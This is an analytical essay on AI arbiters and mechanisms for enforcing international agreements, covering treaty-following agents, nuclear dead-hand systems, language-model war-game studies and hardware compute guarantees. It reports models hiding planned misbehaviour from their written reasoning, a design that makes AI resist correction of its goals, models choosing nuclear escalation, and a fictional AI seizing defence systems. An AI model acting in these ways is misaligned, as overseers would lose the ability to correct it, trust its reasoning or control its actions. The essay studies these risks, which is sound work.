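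Treaty-following AI obeys the state that deploys it except where an order would breach a designated treaty. States A and B would negotiate the text, and each would build its agents to follow it. Each state would keep control of its own agents and weapons. The treaty would act as a technical limit on what the agents do, so their compliance would not depend on respect for the law or fear of punishment.

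Suppose A's leaders tell an agent to disable the radars that warn B of a nuclear attack. In the simplest design that Maas and Olasunkanmi describe, the agent writes out its reasoning before it acts:

1. It looks for parts of the treaty that the order might breach, and finds the clause about B's survival.
2. It works through the plausible readings of that clause.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other international law or the rulings of a tribunal named in the treaty, and ranks the readings.
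4. It estimates the chance that the order would breach the treaty and compares this with an acceptable level of legal risk, which the treaty itself could set.
5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and may suggest a lawful alternative. Otherwise it can go ahead.

A full legal analysis of every order would be slow and expensive, so the agents might do a quick check on routine orders or look up how other agents handled similar ones.

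The agents could interpret the text under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires reading a treaty in good faith and giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Or A and B could write their own rules of interpretation and appoint a tribunal. Because AI can handle very long documents, A and B could also set out obligations for individual military bases or undersea cables. This detail would help because "survival" is vague. It plainly covers nuclear attack, but A and B might disagree about whether it covers a blockade or a campaign to bring down B's government. AI models also tend to give users the answers they want, so A's agents might favour strained readings or assume facts that suit A.

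A could evade the treaty by using human staff, or agents in a department that the treaty does not cover. It could also divide a forbidden campaign into small steps. If the treaty allowed a 2 per cent risk of a breach for each action, 500 actions at that limit would produce ten breaches on average. A might also leave the treaty lawfully. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice, and if A's treaty had a similar clause, its agents would wait until the notice period ended and then help A dominate B.

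### Whether the stated reasoning governs the action

The written analysis would protect B only if it determined what the agent did. Deeks and Hollis found that models could describe the right legal method without having used it. Maas and Olasunkanmi review experiments in which hints slipped into a question changed a model's answer, but its explanation did not mention them. In other experiments they review, researchers penalised models for openly planning to misbehave, and the models learned to leave the plan out of their written reasoning. Law may be especially prone to this problem because a false step in a legal argument can make the desired answer easier to reach, whereas one in a long calculation will often spoil the answer.

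Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that A and B might need only to predict the agents' decisions. They could test the agents until both accepted the results, much as people assess a human judge by whether similar cases get similar rulings. But people have more reason to think that a human judge understands legal concepts as the drafters did than to think that a machine does. For B, the decisive test would be how the agents responded to an order from a dominant A, and neither state could stage that realistically before it mattered.

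Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, object to the whole approach, calling the legal check "merely advanced prompt engineering" and arguing that real control comes from restricting which systems an agent's software can reach. Denying an agent access to A's missiles would indeed be safer than trusting it to refuse a launch order, but access controls cannot settle every question about a treaty. An agent that needs satellites to forecast the weather might also be able to use them to jam B's warning system, and something would still have to decide which orders were lawful. A also sets the permissions on its own computers, so B would need proof that A had not changed them. Maas and Olasunkanmi do not claim that written reasoning is the best or most robust method, and they judged the agents of 2025 too unreliable for the scheme.

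### Removing the option

Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a measure that makes it extremely difficult or impossible for A to break its promise. A might build AI that cannot design decisive weapons, perhaps by building limits into the chips, or AI that could design them but will not, even when ordered to. A perfect guarantee would solve both the power-shift and the type-shift problems, because A's later strength and wishes would no longer matter.

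B would have to verify that the AI systems A had declared carried the guarantee, and that A had no others. Anyone with access to a model's weights can also remove its trained refusals cheaply. Even with a sound guarantee, an AI that refused to design weapons could still invent materials or engines that A's engineers turned into weapons. Preventing this might mean giving up much useful research.

A could also ask its current AI to help build a successor without the guarantee. Patell and Guest consider a rule under which each system refuses to help build a successor that lacks the same guarantee. If this worked, the promise could outlast many governments, but the rule would have to be very reliable. If each generation had a 99 per cent chance of passing the guarantee on intact, the guarantee would have about a 60 per cent chance of surviving fifty generations. A's engineers might also build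 a successor without the AI's help, or with help from an unrestricted foreign system.

Patell and Guest warn that the rule would deliberately suppress people's ability to change an AI's goals, an ability many researchers consider necessary for preventing accidents. The rule conflicts with corrigibility, the property of not resisting correction. They add that the same technique could lock in badly chosen or malicious principles. If the first system took "B's survival" to mean the survival of B's present government, every later system might help to protect that government from its own citizens, and A and B might be unable to correct the mistake.

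### Deposits, locked weapons and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also describe three more speculative mechanisms, which they think the United States is very unlikely to accept today. These mechanisms are meant more to limit what A could gain from a first strike than to make A's AI trustworthy. They define a first strike as an attack intended to prevent or severely limit retaliation.

In an escrow arrangement, A gives a third party a deposit, which A loses if it breaks its promise. This could work well for a limited dispute. In the earlier territorial dispute, war would bring A an extra 0.1 a year once it was stronger. With the same discount factor of 0.95, a deposit worth just over two years of the whole territory's value would cancel that gain. In the better bargain, where B held everything for the first year, a deposit of about a fifth of one year's value would be enough. But dominating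 B might be worth far more than A could or would deposit.

A could also wait until it had its deposit back and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest that A keep a large number of AI chips in another country and use them remotely. A would lose little while it kept its promise, but the host could seize or destroy the chips if A broke it. A might still build replacement chips at home or take the originals by force. If the host were ready to destroy the chips at the first sign of an attack on B, A would have to attack both countries at once. Another option is to return the deposit a fixed time after A reaches an agreed level of AI, which would give B time to catch up.

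Active shields, an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, are weapons with built-in limits that prevent or restrict their use for attack. If A's missiles could fire only after their sensors had detected aggression by B, A could defend itself without being able to strike first. B would need to confirm that this restriction worked, that it covered most of A's arsenal and that A was not building weapons without it. The locks that prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation are a partial precedent, but they restrain individuals rather than the state that owns the weapon.

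A could try to unlock its shields by faking an attack by B, and B could try to keep them locked by hiding a real attack. Each would also have a motive to propose sensors it secretly knew how to fool. A simpler lock might disable A's missiles whenever they entered B's airspace, since a missile's location is easier to determine than who started a war. But A could not use those missiles to retaliate either, so this lock would weaken A's deterrent as well as its ability to attack.

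Automatic degradation would disable some of A's important systems if A struck first, for example by cutting the power to its military data centres. This would give B a motive to fake an attack by A. Jamming a signal may be easier than forging an authenticated message, but fooling radar or earthquake sensors into a false alarm may be easier than hiding a real attack from them. A detector with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each year would have about a 26 per cent chance of at least one in 30 years. An override would protect A from false alarms, but A could also use it to escape the penalty for a real attack.

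Patell and Guest cite the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a precedent. If any participant reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result. A switch on country A's own power supply would not depend on other governments' cooperation, although A could still train new AI systems or build new data centres beyond the switch's reach.

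### Threats that nobody can withdraw

A device that makes promises credible can do the same for threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that advanced AI might let a country commit irrevocably to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating would hurt that country too. This might deter such an attack, but the same method could support extortion. Suppose country B threatens to launch its nuclear missiles unless country A hands over a province. A can normally doubt the threat, because B would be destroyed in return. If B had verifiably given the decision to a machine that nobody could override, A would have to take the threat seriously.

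MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that blackmail favours reckless groups, since a group that values many lives cannot credibly threaten to destroy them. Binding commitments could let a cautious government make such threats credibly too. If A and B each set up a machine to enforce its threats before learning of the other's, both might have to carry out threats they had never expected to carry out.

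Patell and Guest worry that once A can bind itself, its rivals will have more reason to pressure it into doing so. B might also demand that A promise to abandon an ally, and A could no longer object that nobody would believe such a promise. They suggest that researchers focus on mechanisms suited to reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty. Active shields fit this description because a country cannot threaten a first strike with a weapon that is unable to strike first. Treaty bots and treaty-following AI are less selective, since they could enforce almost any treaty.

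International law offers a partial safeguard. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by an unlawful threat or use of force, so a treaty-following AI might refuse to honour an extorted treaty. But A made its own promise because it feared a preventive attack by B, so A's agents might declare that promise void too if they read the rule broadly.

Another reply is that, in theory, the victims of extortion could also bind themselves. If A had visibly made itself unable to give in, B would gain nothing from a threat. This works only if A commits before B makes its threat irrevocable and B knows that A has done so, which gives both sides a reason to commit first.

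### Compared with an enforcing arbiter

These devices spread power more widely than an enforcing arbiter would, so a single mistake should usually do less damage.

| Device | Who holds the weapons? | What could a serious mistake do? |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty-following AI | A and B | Make an agent refuse a lawful order or obey an unlawful one |
| Escrow | A and B | Cost A its deposit unfairly |
| Active shields | A and B, with locks | Leave A undefended, or let it strike first |
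| Automatic degradation | A and B | Disable A's systems during a crisis |
| Treaty bot | A and B, unless they arm the bot | Punish A for something it did not do |
| Enforcing arbiter | The arbiter | Impose a wrong decision by force that neither state can stop |

Because these devices are narrow, they also cannot bind C if it never signed, protect B from C, or settle a dispute that the treaty's drafters did not foresee. A can lose its deposit for attacking B, but that does not restore B. The devices also have to be in place while B can still credibly refuse to wait, because once A is dominant, it would have little reason to accept them.

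An enforcing arbiter could fill these gaps only if it remained more powerful than A at its strongest. A and B would then both depend on the arbiter's promise, just as B now depends on A's.

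## Giving the arbiter weapons

An arbiter that had to remain stronger than A at its strongest would need its own forces or some control over A's. The mildest option is a veto over launches. A and B would keep their missiles but fit them with locks that open only when both the arbiter and the government that owns the missile send a code. The arbiter would withhold its code from a state planning a surprise attack and release it to a state that had come under attack.

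A veto could leave deterrence intact even if nobody fully trusted the arbiter. Suppose B would gain 20 from a strike that A did not answer and lose 100 from one that A did. B does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in six chance that the arbiter would release A's missiles. A would be much less reassured by a chance that low. The designers would also have to decide what the locks do if someone destroys the arbiter. If they stay shut, B can disarm A by attacking the arbiter first, and if they open, B can free its own missiles by destroying the arbiter.

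An arbiter that held only interceptors would deter attacks by making them fail. Suppose each missile has a 95 per cent chance of being shot down. If B fired the 100 missiles that the treaty in the earlier dispute allows, the interceptors would have a 0.6 per cent chance of stopping them all. Against 10 missiles the chance would be 60 per cent, so a shield would work best after both states had made deep cuts. The shield would also have to protect both states equally well, because a state with better protection could attack with less fear of retaliation.

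Drones, ships and cyber weapons would let the arbiter repel a limited invasion or break a blockade. To punish a nuclear attack, it would probably need nuclear weapons too. But once B had destroyed A, killing B's citizens would save nobody in A, so an arbiter that valued human life would have a reason not to retaliate, and B might count on that. The designers could bind the arbiter to retaliate anyway. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. But if such a threat failed to deter an attack, the arbiter would kill millions of people for nothing.

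The weapons also have to be kept somewhere, and the host country could seize them. The Baruch Plan would have spread the Authority's plants among many countries, so that a country that seized the plants on its soil would not gain a decisive lead. Submarines would be harder to seize, although they need ports. If the arbiter held all the world's major weapons, no host could safely try to seize them, but nobody could stop the arbiter.

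### From Perimeter to an American "dead hand"

In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union considered a fully automated system for nuclear retaliation, according to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations. The system it built, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, kept people in the process. An article in War on the Rocks says that if Perimeter detected signs of a nuclear attack and could not reach the Soviet leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman explains that the leaders had to activate the system beforehand, and that a few officers in a deep bunker would make the final decision. If they chose to retaliate, they would launch command rockets that broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles.

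Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, argued that it protected against haste, because leaders who were confident of retaliation even after their own deaths had less reason to launch at the first warning. Because Moscow kept the system secret, it could reassure Soviet leaders but not deter American ones. An arbiter would have to make its threat public, and A and B would then both study how to get around it.

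In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin argued that new weapons were leaving presidents too little time to respond. Soviet bombers had needed hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles need about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles about 15, and a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six minutes to respond. Lowther and McGiffin suggested that the president choose responses in advance and that an AI detect an attack, select the appropriate response and direct it. Perimeter looked for signs that an attack had already happened, whereas the proposed American system would act on its own assessment of an incoming one.

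*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), a report on the proposal, summarised it as giving AI "control over the launch button". Lowther and McGiffin were more tentative, presenting the system as one of four options, alongside an arsenal better able to survive a first strike, a policy of striking first on warning, and weapons that would leave rivals equally little time. They also noted that an AI cannot learn nuclear war by repeated play, as it can Go. Five years later they renewed the proposal in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, citing China's nuclear expansion, Russia's threats over Ukraine and North Korea's growing arsenal.

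In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) disputed the claim that leaders have too little time to respond to an attack. He argued that Russia's new hypersonic glide vehicle is slower over a long flight than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives leaders more warning. Russia's nuclear torpedo cannot reach a command centre in Nebraska, and submarine-launched cruise missiles have threatened Washington for decades. He also listed cheaper remedies, including mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight, and sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government is gone.

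O'Brien's argument is the stronger one, and it matters more for an arbiter than for the United States. A president has to hurry only if the incoming missiles might destroy the means of retaliation. An arbiter with well-hidden submarines could wait for days, gather evidence and even hear B's defence before punishing anyone. Only interception has to happen within minutes, and a mistake there does far less harm, because firing at a phantom missile usually wastes only the interceptor. An arbiter could therefore combine fast defences with very slow weapons of punishment, an arrangement that any frightened government would find hard to adopt.

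### False alarms

On 9 November 1979, data from a training scenario got into a live warning system, and screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without the president on board. Officers checked directly with the satellites and radars, which had detected no launches, and called off the alert within minutes.

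The following June, American screens showed two incoming missiles, and soon about two hundred. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing in ways that made no sense, and the sensors again detected no missiles. A 46-cent computer chip had been putting 2s where a routine test message should have had 0s.

The Soviet case, on 26 September 1983, was harder to judge. A new satellite system reported five American missiles, just over three weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner and killed 269 people. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a false alarm although he could not be certain. He thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. Ground radar later confirmed that nothing was coming. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

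These episodes give only limited support to the claim, often drawn from them, that a human must decide. In the two American cases, people compared one source with another, which a machine could have done faster. Petrov considered whether the attack made sense, which a capable AI might also do. The danger would have come from a system with a fixed rule to fire when the screen showed missiles. The three cases also can't show that people catch nearly all false alarms, because if someone had missed one, there might be no one left to study it.

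A simple calculation shows why that rule would be so dangerous. Suppose a real attack comes on one day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years. The arbiter's sensors detect 99 per cent of real attacks and give a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. The chance that an alarm is real is then

(0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.99999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.09.

An arbiter that retaliated after every alarm would hit an innocent state about ten times out of eleven. Even perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 9.0 to 9.1 per cent. Reducing false alarms to one day in a million would raise it to about 91 per cent.

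Testers could not confirm such a low rate by waiting, because to be 95 per cent confident of it they would need about three million days without a false alarm, or more than 8,000 years. They could simulate the days instead, but a simulation includes only the causes of error that someone has thought of. The designers of Petrov's satellites had evidently not allowed for those clouds.

A second kind of sensor is a better remedy. Suppose satellites and radars each give a false alarm on one day in 10,000, for unrelated reasons. Both will give one on the same day only once in 100 million days, and an alarm from both is real about 99.9 per cent of the time. But if one false alarm in a hundred comes from a common-mode failure, which affects both sensors at once, such as a fault in shared software, that share falls to about 91 per cent.

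An enemy can also fake alarms. If C wanted the arbiter to attack B, and faked a convincing launch from B on one day in 10,000, again only about 9 per cent of alarms would be real, however good the equipment. O'Brien points out that adversaries have every incentive to feed sensors false data before a crisis, and that fighting then damages the sensors and communications. The arbiter therefore couldn't rely on its picture of the world the way a Go program can rely on knowing where the stones are. A superintelligent arbiter might be better at spotting fakes, but its power would also make it more valuable to fool, because C could get B attacked without fighting B itself.

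Tension makes the judgment harder. If the chance of an attack on a given day rises to one in 1,000 during a crisis, about 91 per cent of the alarms from the original sensors would be real, given their false alarm rate of one day in 10,000. An arbiter would be right to take those alarms more seriously, but it would then be most willing to act on a false one when both states were closest to fighting.

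The problem of testing is old. Jon Lindsay's earlier article *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* recounts how the computer scientist David Parnas resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on the software for "Star Wars", the American plan for an automated missile shield. Parnas objected that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions, and that the enemy could change its missiles and decoys on the day of battle. Military software usually becomes reliable through repairs in the field. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers. A war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

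A superintelligent AI might repair its own code in seconds, which would answer the last objection. But intelligence alone would not let it recognize a decoy if the enemy had never used one before. A and B could show the arbiter their missile designs, but then they would have to trust it with some of their best-kept secrets.

### Language models in war games

Researchers have tested how today's language models behave when they command a state's forces in a simulated crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment. In each run, one model controlled eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. The researchers ran five models ten times from each of three starting points: calm,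 an invasion and a cyberattack.

All five models escalated at first, and none showed statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in about 0.2 per cent of their actions or less. GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training, used them in about 7 per cent, and once explained, "We have it! Let's use it." All five models are now obsolete, and Rivera and colleagues offered the experiment only as an illustration of the risk.

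Simple changes to how a model is used can reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the calm version with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Making its answers less random cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Adding fewer than 50 words that asked it to think about de-escalation cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear strikes. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. However, an equally short instruction might make a model escalate more, so A and B would have to guard the arbiter's instructions closely.

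The later crises that Payne simulated were much more violent. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers, for 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the rival's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident, and the other side could not tell that it was accidental.

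The models used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. When one side took an action at the nuclear level, its opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and an accident escalated it. In one of those games, GPT-5.2 had described its strikes as "strictly limited to military targets".

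In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent. Payne cautions that the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways too, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. Even so, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have thought it too peaceable, and an enforcing arbiter would routinely issue ultimatums, which set deadlines.

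The newest of these experiments, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. It put multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. Threats were more common, and the combined share of answers for nuclear threats or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

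The models' inconsistency is more worrying for an arbiter. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent of them, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. As in the team's earlier benchmark, the advice also depended on the country. Models chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, and the researchers decline to call it bias. But a state that lost a case would want to know whether the arbiter would have decided differently if it had considered the same file again.

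The two recent results are closer than they look. Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. His games averaged about 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include nuclear use. Repetition therefore explains part of the difference, and the rest probably comes from rivals reacting to each other and from the way Payne set up the crises. In some scenarios, he told a player that its opportunity might not come again.

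The multiple-choice format may also make models look harsher than they are. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options in a small sample of the arms-control questions, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation instead each time.

We can't use these games to estimate how often a real system would launch weapons. Either the states or the crises were imaginary, no lives were at stake, and neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players face the same decisions for comparison. Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar exercises tend to be more cautious. The models also always played or advised one of the rivals, never an armed third party with no territory to lose. The games are good evidence that a model can make different decisions about weapons when it faces a deadline, when a few words of its instructions change, or when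 the same game is run again. That is enough to rule out giving these models an arsenal, but we can infer little from it about a superintelligent system built to be an arbiter.

### What governments have promised

Governments have mostly promised to keep such decisions for themselves. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) reports that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. Jensen and colleagues find that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have made some pledge of this kind. The Shenzhen understanding of 2026 extended the idea to major military operations.

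American law also favours human control, though not very strictly. The defence authorisation act for 2025 states a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. A tougher bill from 2023 would have denied federal money to any autonomous system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but it stalled. For other weapons, a 2023 Pentagon directive required designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but did not ban autonomous weapons.

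In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on autonomous weapons, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. Most nuclear-armed states did not support a 2025 resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. Neither resolution is binding. The main negotiations take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a group of experts had a mandate to finish its work by the review conference scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026. The group works by consensus, so Russia, the United States, India or any other military power that has opposed a binding treaty can block one.

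The Geneva drafts describe an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. Nearly everything an enforcing arbiter would hold fits that description, except a veto over launches. If A's president and the arbiter must both agree before A can launch, a human still makes every decision to use nuclear weapons, and the arbiter can only refuse. The pledges therefore allow an AI that prevents launches, though none of the governments that made them has proposed one.

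Human control can also be merely nominal. A president with six minutes, a single recommended option and no way to check the warning may do little more than approve the software's choice. None of these pledges sets a minimum time for deliberation.

### Haste, shared faults and machine speed

The best argument for handing over the weapons is that people are bad at controlling them. Leaders get tired and frightened, and they act on poor information. O'Brien describes how American intelligence photographed a Soviet ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a base known for storing nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. During the crisis, American commanders were planning to bomb and invade the island without knowing that the pictures suggested nuclear warheads were already there. An AI could have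 made the connection in seconds, though it would not have needed weapons to do that.

Giving all nuclear weapons to one arbiter could also make a mistaken launch less likely, even if the arbiter's judgment were no better than a human government's. Suppose each of the nine nuclear-armed states has a one in 1,000 chance each year of launching by mistake. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 0.9 per cent a year. If they all gave up their weapons to an arbiter as error-prone as any one of them, the chance would fall to 0.1 per cent.

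However, an arbiter with most of the world's weapons could make the same mistake everywhere at once. When one government errs, the others can telephone it or hold their fire, and their officials do not all share its faults. Running three copies of the arbiter and taking a vote would protect against a broken chip, but not against a false belief that all three had learned in training, or against a decision by all three to exceed their instructions, as some AI agents did in 2026. The argument for putting weapons in fewer hands also relies on an error rate that nobody could measure in advance, because the test would take too long, as with the 8,000 years needed to test the sensors.

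Fear may also be useful. Payne suggests that it helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that models may treat nuclear war abstractly because they feel no horror at it. If so, the immunity to fear that Kissinger and colleagues admired in a judge could be dangerous in whoever controls the missiles. This is speculation about present models, and designers might find another way to give an arbiter an equally strong aversion to killing.

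Speed is the other great danger. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped to drive American share prices down by several per cent within minutes, before anyone understood why. A futures exchange then paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices steadied and soon recovered. No program had to malfunction, since each was reacting to the others as its owner intended. Military systems that respond to each other within seconds could escalate in the same way, with no equivalent of the exchange to pause them.

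Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, imagines the extreme case, in which the United States and China each have an AI far beyond human ability by 2027. The American AI pleads with the government for unrestricted access to all defence systems, insisting that nothing else can stop the Chinese one from destroying the free world. On 27 May 2030 it takes control. Within 12 hours the Chinese AI puts the threat at almost 100 per cent and attacks. The two systems destroy each other and nearly all advanced technology, returning humanity to the seventeenth century. The American rules, at least, had forbidden directly harming a human being, and neither AI had done so.

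The scenario is a thought experiment, and Zweibelson gives no reason why two superintelligent systems could not have negotiated. Its most plausible part is that the transfer prompts the attack, just as B in the earlier example fights in the year before A grows stronger. A jointly built arbiter would reduce this danger, since neither state would gain the weapons that the other gave up. But the states could hardly hand over everything at the same moment, and whichever disarmed faster would be exposed. They could transfer the weapons in small steps, perhaps ten missiles each at a time, and stop if either side cheated.

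A and B could also let an arbiter pause their armies, as the exchange paused trading. The arbiter would have the power to freeze both sides' automated forces for an hour while their leaders talked, but it would have no weapons. A false alarm would then usually lead to an hour's delay rather than the destruction of a city. The pause would work only if all the forces obeyed it, including any that A or B had never declared. A state about to lose a battle would also welcome an excuse to call for a pause.

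## Giving the arbiter control of computing systems

An arbiter that could pause both armies would still be in danger if one side trained a more capable AI in a secret data centre. That AI might design weapons the arbiter could not stop, or break into the arbiter's own computers. An enforcing arbiter would therefore need some power over computing, both to find and stop rival AI projects and to protect itself. Someone who gained access to its weights could alter them to change its rulings, or copy them to practise deceiving it.

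### Reading, halting and running

States could give the arbiter very different amounts of access to their data centres.

| Access | What the arbiter could do | What a fault could do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | See which jobs run on which chips, and report violations | Leak secrets or raise a false alarm |
| Halting | Stop a job, or withhold a permit it needs | Shut down hospitals, banks or air defences that rely on the chips |
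| Full administrative control | Install software, change passwords, move data and start jobs of its own | Turn every chip to the arbiter's use and falsify the record of what it did |

Even monitoring computing systems, without controlling them, is hard to do well. Scher and Thiergart would rely more on tracking chips than on searching for covert data centres, which may be hard to find, because the chips come from a narrow supply chain. Inspectors would count the chips, and the operator of each data centre would then account for how they had been used. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of more than a million chip-hours, and a data centre has 10,000 chips. In 30 days they provide 7.2 million chip-hours, so to rule out a forbidden run the operator has to account for at least 6.2 million, or 86 per cent. But several data centres can train one model together. If a state has ten of this size,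 it has to account for almost 99 per cent of their combined chip-hours, and more still if a run can last for several months.

Some limits can be enforced without the arbiter reading the data that chips process. Scher and Thiergart consider it promising to give a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to each other but only a slow connection to the outside. The chips could still send out written answers, but they could not exchange the much larger volumes of data needed to train a big model jointly with other groups.

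An arbiter that could only halt computing jobs could not use the chips itself. If large jobs required its permits, the designers would have to decide what happens to those jobs if someone destroys the arbiter, just as they would with launch codes. Full administrative control is much harder to limit, and the arbiter would have a plausible reason to ask for it, since defending a network against hackers often means changing its software quickly.

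### Rules built into the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the first of three reports commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describes security hardware that manufacturers would add to AI chips. The hardware would make it possible to limit computing without giving any AI, or any single government, general control of it.

Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", which would sit between the chip and the outside world and could read all data entering or leaving the chip. If A trains a model on 20,000 such chips, each guarantee processor counts its own chip's calculations and signs the count with a secret key. The processors then combine their counts into one signed statement that the total was below the treaty limit. B can check the signature without learning the exact total or anything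 about the model's design.

The owners could use the hardware only to prove such claims, or they could let it enforce rules, for example by blocking any training run above the limit. Petrie and colleagues leave open whether the chip's owner, one government or a group of states would write the rules. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that a few major states or blocs act as approvers, whose public keys the manufacturer would put into each device. A chip would accept new rules only if all the approvers had signed them. The approvers could vote instead, but if 67 votes out of 100 were enough to change the rules, any power with fewer than 34 would have to worry that the others might combine to slow down its chips.

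Each set of rules would expire after a fixed time, perhaps three months, and a chip without a current set would lock. Otherwise a state could keep running old, looser rules after its rival had adopted strict ones. But an approver could then threaten to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign anything. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller number of approvers extend the existing rules. If one signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If two of three approvers had to sign, any two could coerce the third. Technical fixes might help, such as numbering every signature so that nobody could issue two conflicting ones, but Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research.

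If states only want to verify past behaviour, the seal needs to show inspectors whether someone has opened the enclosure, according to Petrie and Aarne (2025) in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. To make a promise about the future binding, it has to disable the chip before an intruder can bypass the rules. Sensors would detect the intrusion, wipe the secret keys and perhaps blow thousands of microscopic fuses. The designers would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

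A state might also sabotage the hardware during manufacture. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors take apart about one finished device in a thousand. If a batch contained 1,000 sabotaged devices, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one, but with 100 the chance would be only about 10 per cent. Inspectors would therefore be more likely to catch a state evading a limit on training, which would take a great many sabotaged chips, than one stealing a powerful model, which might take only one. If A and B could not agree on a common design, they could each supply a guarantee processor, put one state's enclosure inside the other's, and require the two outputs to match, so that neither would have to trust the other's components.

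### What is left for an AI to do

None of these steps needs an AI. The guarantee processor would run a published program that both states had examined. An arbiter could read the signed statements and tell A and B when something looked wrong, or it could hold one of three keys that were all needed to approve a large training run. It could then block a run, but it could not start one or change the rules on its own, and it could not see inside a model.

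Even a read-only arbiter might help an agreement to last. Aarne and Petrie give the value of keeping the agreement as 1 and the value of winning an AI race as V. If d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w is the chance that the first state to cheat wins it, neither side gains by cheating as long as

V × (1 − d) × w < 1.

Suppose that losing the race, like catastrophe, has a value of zero. If V is 1.5 and d is 10 per cent, the agreement holds while w is below 74 per cent. If slow inspections gave a cheat an 80 per cent chance of winning, and an arbiter's earlier warning reduced this to 60 per cent, the warning alone would mean that cheating was no longer worthwhile. But the result depends on how much the states value victory. If each valued it at 2, w would have to be below about 56 per cent, which is only slightly better than even odds.

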